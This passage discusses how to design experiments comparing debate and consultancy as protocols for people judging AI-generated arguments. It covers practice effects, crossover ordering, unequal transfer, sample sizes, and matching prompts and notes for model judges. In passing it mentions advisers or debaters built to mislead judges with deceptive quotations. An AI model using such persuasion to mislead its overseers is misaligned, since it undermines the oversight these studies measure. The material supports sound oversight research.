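An experiment on beginners would lead people to choose debate, even though experienced overseers would do better with consultancy. This is only a possibility, because no study has measured separate learning curves for the two protocols with skilled judges. Advisers would also improve with experience, which could keep consultancy accuracy from rising. The experienced judges in the study by Khan and colleagues still did ten points better with debate, which is evidence against a reversal as large as the one in the table. However, those judges had little chance to practise asking questions.

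Researchers can partly answer the question by having each person judge more debates. Someone who judges ten debates provides one result as a beginner and nine later ones. If a study reports accuracy for first sessions separately, letting people continue adds the later results without losing the beginner ones.

### Repeating sessions without mixing up the protocols

The simplest design keeps each judge on one protocol, so nothing a judge learns under one can carry over to the other. Researchers randomly assign half the judges to debate and half to consultancy, start both groups at the same time, and give everyone the same number of sessions so that both groups get equal practice. The results include a learning curve for each group.

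It also takes far fewer people. Verdicts by the same judge resemble one another somewhat, so each repeated verdict tells researchers a little less than a verdict from a new person. A standard correction multiplies the number of sessions by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of sessions per judge and r is the correlation between one judge's verdicts. The variation between judges in New York suggests a value of r around 0.06 for debates and consultancies between people. With eight sessions each, the factor is 1.42. Detecting the same ten-point gap would take about 730 sessions instead of 510, but only about 90 judges.

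Studies with fewer people usually have everyone judge both protocols. To keep the order from favouring either, researchers can counterbalance it: half the judges start with debate and half with consultancy. In medicine, this is called a crossover trial. Let T be the real difference between consultancy and debate at equal experience. Let a be how much a block of debates improves later consultancies, and b how much a block of consultancies improves later debates. The two halves of the study then measure

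debate first: T + a

consultancy first: T − b

average: T + (a − b) ÷ 2

If practice transfers equally in both directions, a equals b and the average is correct. Otherwise some bias remains. If debates improve later consultancies by 0.4 and consultancies improve later debates by only 0.1, a real effect of −0.7 would appear as −0.55.

Unequal transfer is quite plausible here. A judge who has watched opponents expose misleading quotations learns what to ask an adviser, but learning to demand evidence from an adviser may help less in debate, where the other side supplies it anyway. In a drug trial, researchers can often wait until the first drug has left the patient's body, but waiting doesn't remove what a judge has learned, at least not during a normal study.

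When researchers suspect unequal transfer, they can limit the comparison to the first blocks, in which no judge has yet seen the other protocol. The study then becomes a simpler separate-groups design with half the data. Researchers would learn that they need to do this only after running the study, and a study small enough to need both protocols from every judge is usually too small to detect unequal transfer.

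Another option is to choose the protocol at random before every session, or to shuffle short blocks, such as two debates and two consultancies. This protects against bias from practice and from other changes over time. If the team holds a useful meeting in July or hires new judges in August, both protocols are affected about equally. Parrish and colleagues rotated their crowdworkers through the conditions in a similar way. However, judges never get used to one protocol as a full-time overseer would, and unequal transfer can still affect the result.

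Any balanced order requires both protocols to be ready at the start. In New York, this would have meant waiting until June for consultancy, or until July to include GPT-4. The team would have lost four or five of its seven months of data collection, unless it had developed everything during the pilots. That is a large loss when student debaters are available only at certain times. A less demanding compromise would have been to keep collecting debates at the same rate once consultancy was ready, then compare only sessions from the months when both protocols were running.

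Balancing the order also doesn't stop facts from carrying over. The New York rule of one question per story for each judge does, as long as there are enough stories. To test carryover between questions on the same topic, Carro and colleagues showed 89 people a debate on one question and then asked them about a different one. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question asked before the debate and 58.4% on the question asked after it. The second figure wasn't significantly better than guessing, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so a debate might help quite a lot with related questions. Avoiding related questions would be safer in a study with repeated sessions.

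| Design | Bias that remains | Approximate number of judges to detect 84% against 74% |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement per person | Differences between the two groups | 510 |
| One protocol per person, eight sessions each | Differences between the two groups | 90 |
| Both protocols, eight sessions of each, order balanced | Unequal transfer | 30 to 45 |
| Both protocols, all debates first | Practice, fatigue and transfer | 30 to 45 |

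The last two designs in the table need the same number of judges. Balancing the order costs preparation time, not participants.

### Less learning, or more of it before the test

Researchers can also try to limit how much judges improve with practice by withholding the correct answers. This slows learning without stopping it, so it reduces bias from order, but it also means the experiment tests less skilled judges.

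Long practice before the test works better in the model, because judges improve more slowly as they gain experience. With g = 0.3, a judge's first eight sessions add 0.66 to the log-odds. After 112 sessions, about as many as the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues had before their test, another eight add only 0.02, so it hardly matters whether debate or consultancy comes first.

This works only if judges practise both protocols. Judges who had practised on 100 debates but only 12 consultancies would still be learning skills specific to consultancy when the test began, which would bias the comparison against consultancy, as may have happened in New York. Practice on this scale is also expensive. Researchers who select the best judges after practice, as several teams have done, should choose them before testing either protocol, so that the same people provide both results.

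### Correcting for experience afterwards

When the order wasn't balanced, researchers can add experience to the analysis. For the New York data, this would mean extending the team's statistical model with two counts for every verdict:

log-odds = previous terms + g × ln(1 + earlier sessions of any kind) + h × ln(1 + earlier sessions under the same protocol)

A large g and a small h would indicate general skill, and the reverse would indicate skill specific to a protocol. The estimates would also show the direction of the bias. Michael and colleagues released their data, so others could try to estimate g and h from it if the records include the order of the sessions.

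The correction may not be precise enough to help much. If consultancies nearly always come late, their effect is hard to separate from the effect of experience. If consultancy and experience have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the consultancy effect grows by a factor of 1 ÷ √(1 − 0.8²), or about 1.7. In New York, the standard error would rise from 0.36 to about 0.6, and an effect of −0.7 would no longer be close to significant. Judges hired in summer are the most useful for separating the two effects, because they could start both protocols with little experience.

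The study of COVID-19 claims has an even stricter order, since nobody judged a debate before finishing the consultancies. Researchers could still track accuracy within each phase. If judges did no better in their seventh consultancy than in their first, general practice at judging would be a poor explanation for a ten-point jump between phases. It would be a good explanation if accuracy rose steadily within both phases. With 448 sessions per phase, a ten-point rise from the first half of a phase to the second would be reasonably easy to detect, but a four-point rise wouldn't.

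These analyses need information that studies often leave out. For each verdict, it would help to know the date, the judge, and how many sessions that judge had completed under each protocol, including pilots and sessions as a debater. Researchers should also report when judges received feedback and when people were dropped or selected. Replacing names with codes would protect the judges' identities while still letting readers try their own assumptions about transfer.

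### Matching what models have in their context

g is zero for a judge with fixed weights and no notes. Researchers can run all the debates before all the consultancies, or have the model judge the same question a hundred times, without one session affecting the next. This makes large studies much easier. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models, compared with 507 from people.

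The comparison can still be unfair if the prompts differ. If only the debate prompt gave the judge worked examples, a gain like the six points Khan and colleagues measured with GPT-4-Turbo could account for more than half of a ten-point gap. The New York team avoided a similar imbalance between its GPT-4 debaters and advisers by giving the model two worked examples under each protocol.

Researchers' own practice can also bias the comparison. If a team spends months improving its debate prompts but writes its consultancy prompt in an afternoon, the consultancy adviser may be less persuasive, which tends to make consultancy look more accurate than it would with an equally well-prepared adviser. Giving each protocol the same number of test runs and revisions would help, although the same effort can improve one prompt more than the other.

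Experiments on models that keep notes need the same precautions as experiments on people. A judge that writes itself advice after every few cases has a practice effect, and advice from debates could help or harm it in consultancies. Unlike in a crossover trial with people, researchers can erase the notes and run the second protocol from the same starting point as the first, or copy the notes and test both protocols with identical experience.

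Matching a model with a human judge is harder. If a person has judged eight debates with feedback, researchers could put the same eight transcripts and correct answers in a model's context, but the person and the model might not learn the same amount from them. GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after about four examples, while a person may still be learning at that point. Researchers could instead compare the model without examples to people in their first session, then give both the same number of solved cases and compare how much each improves.
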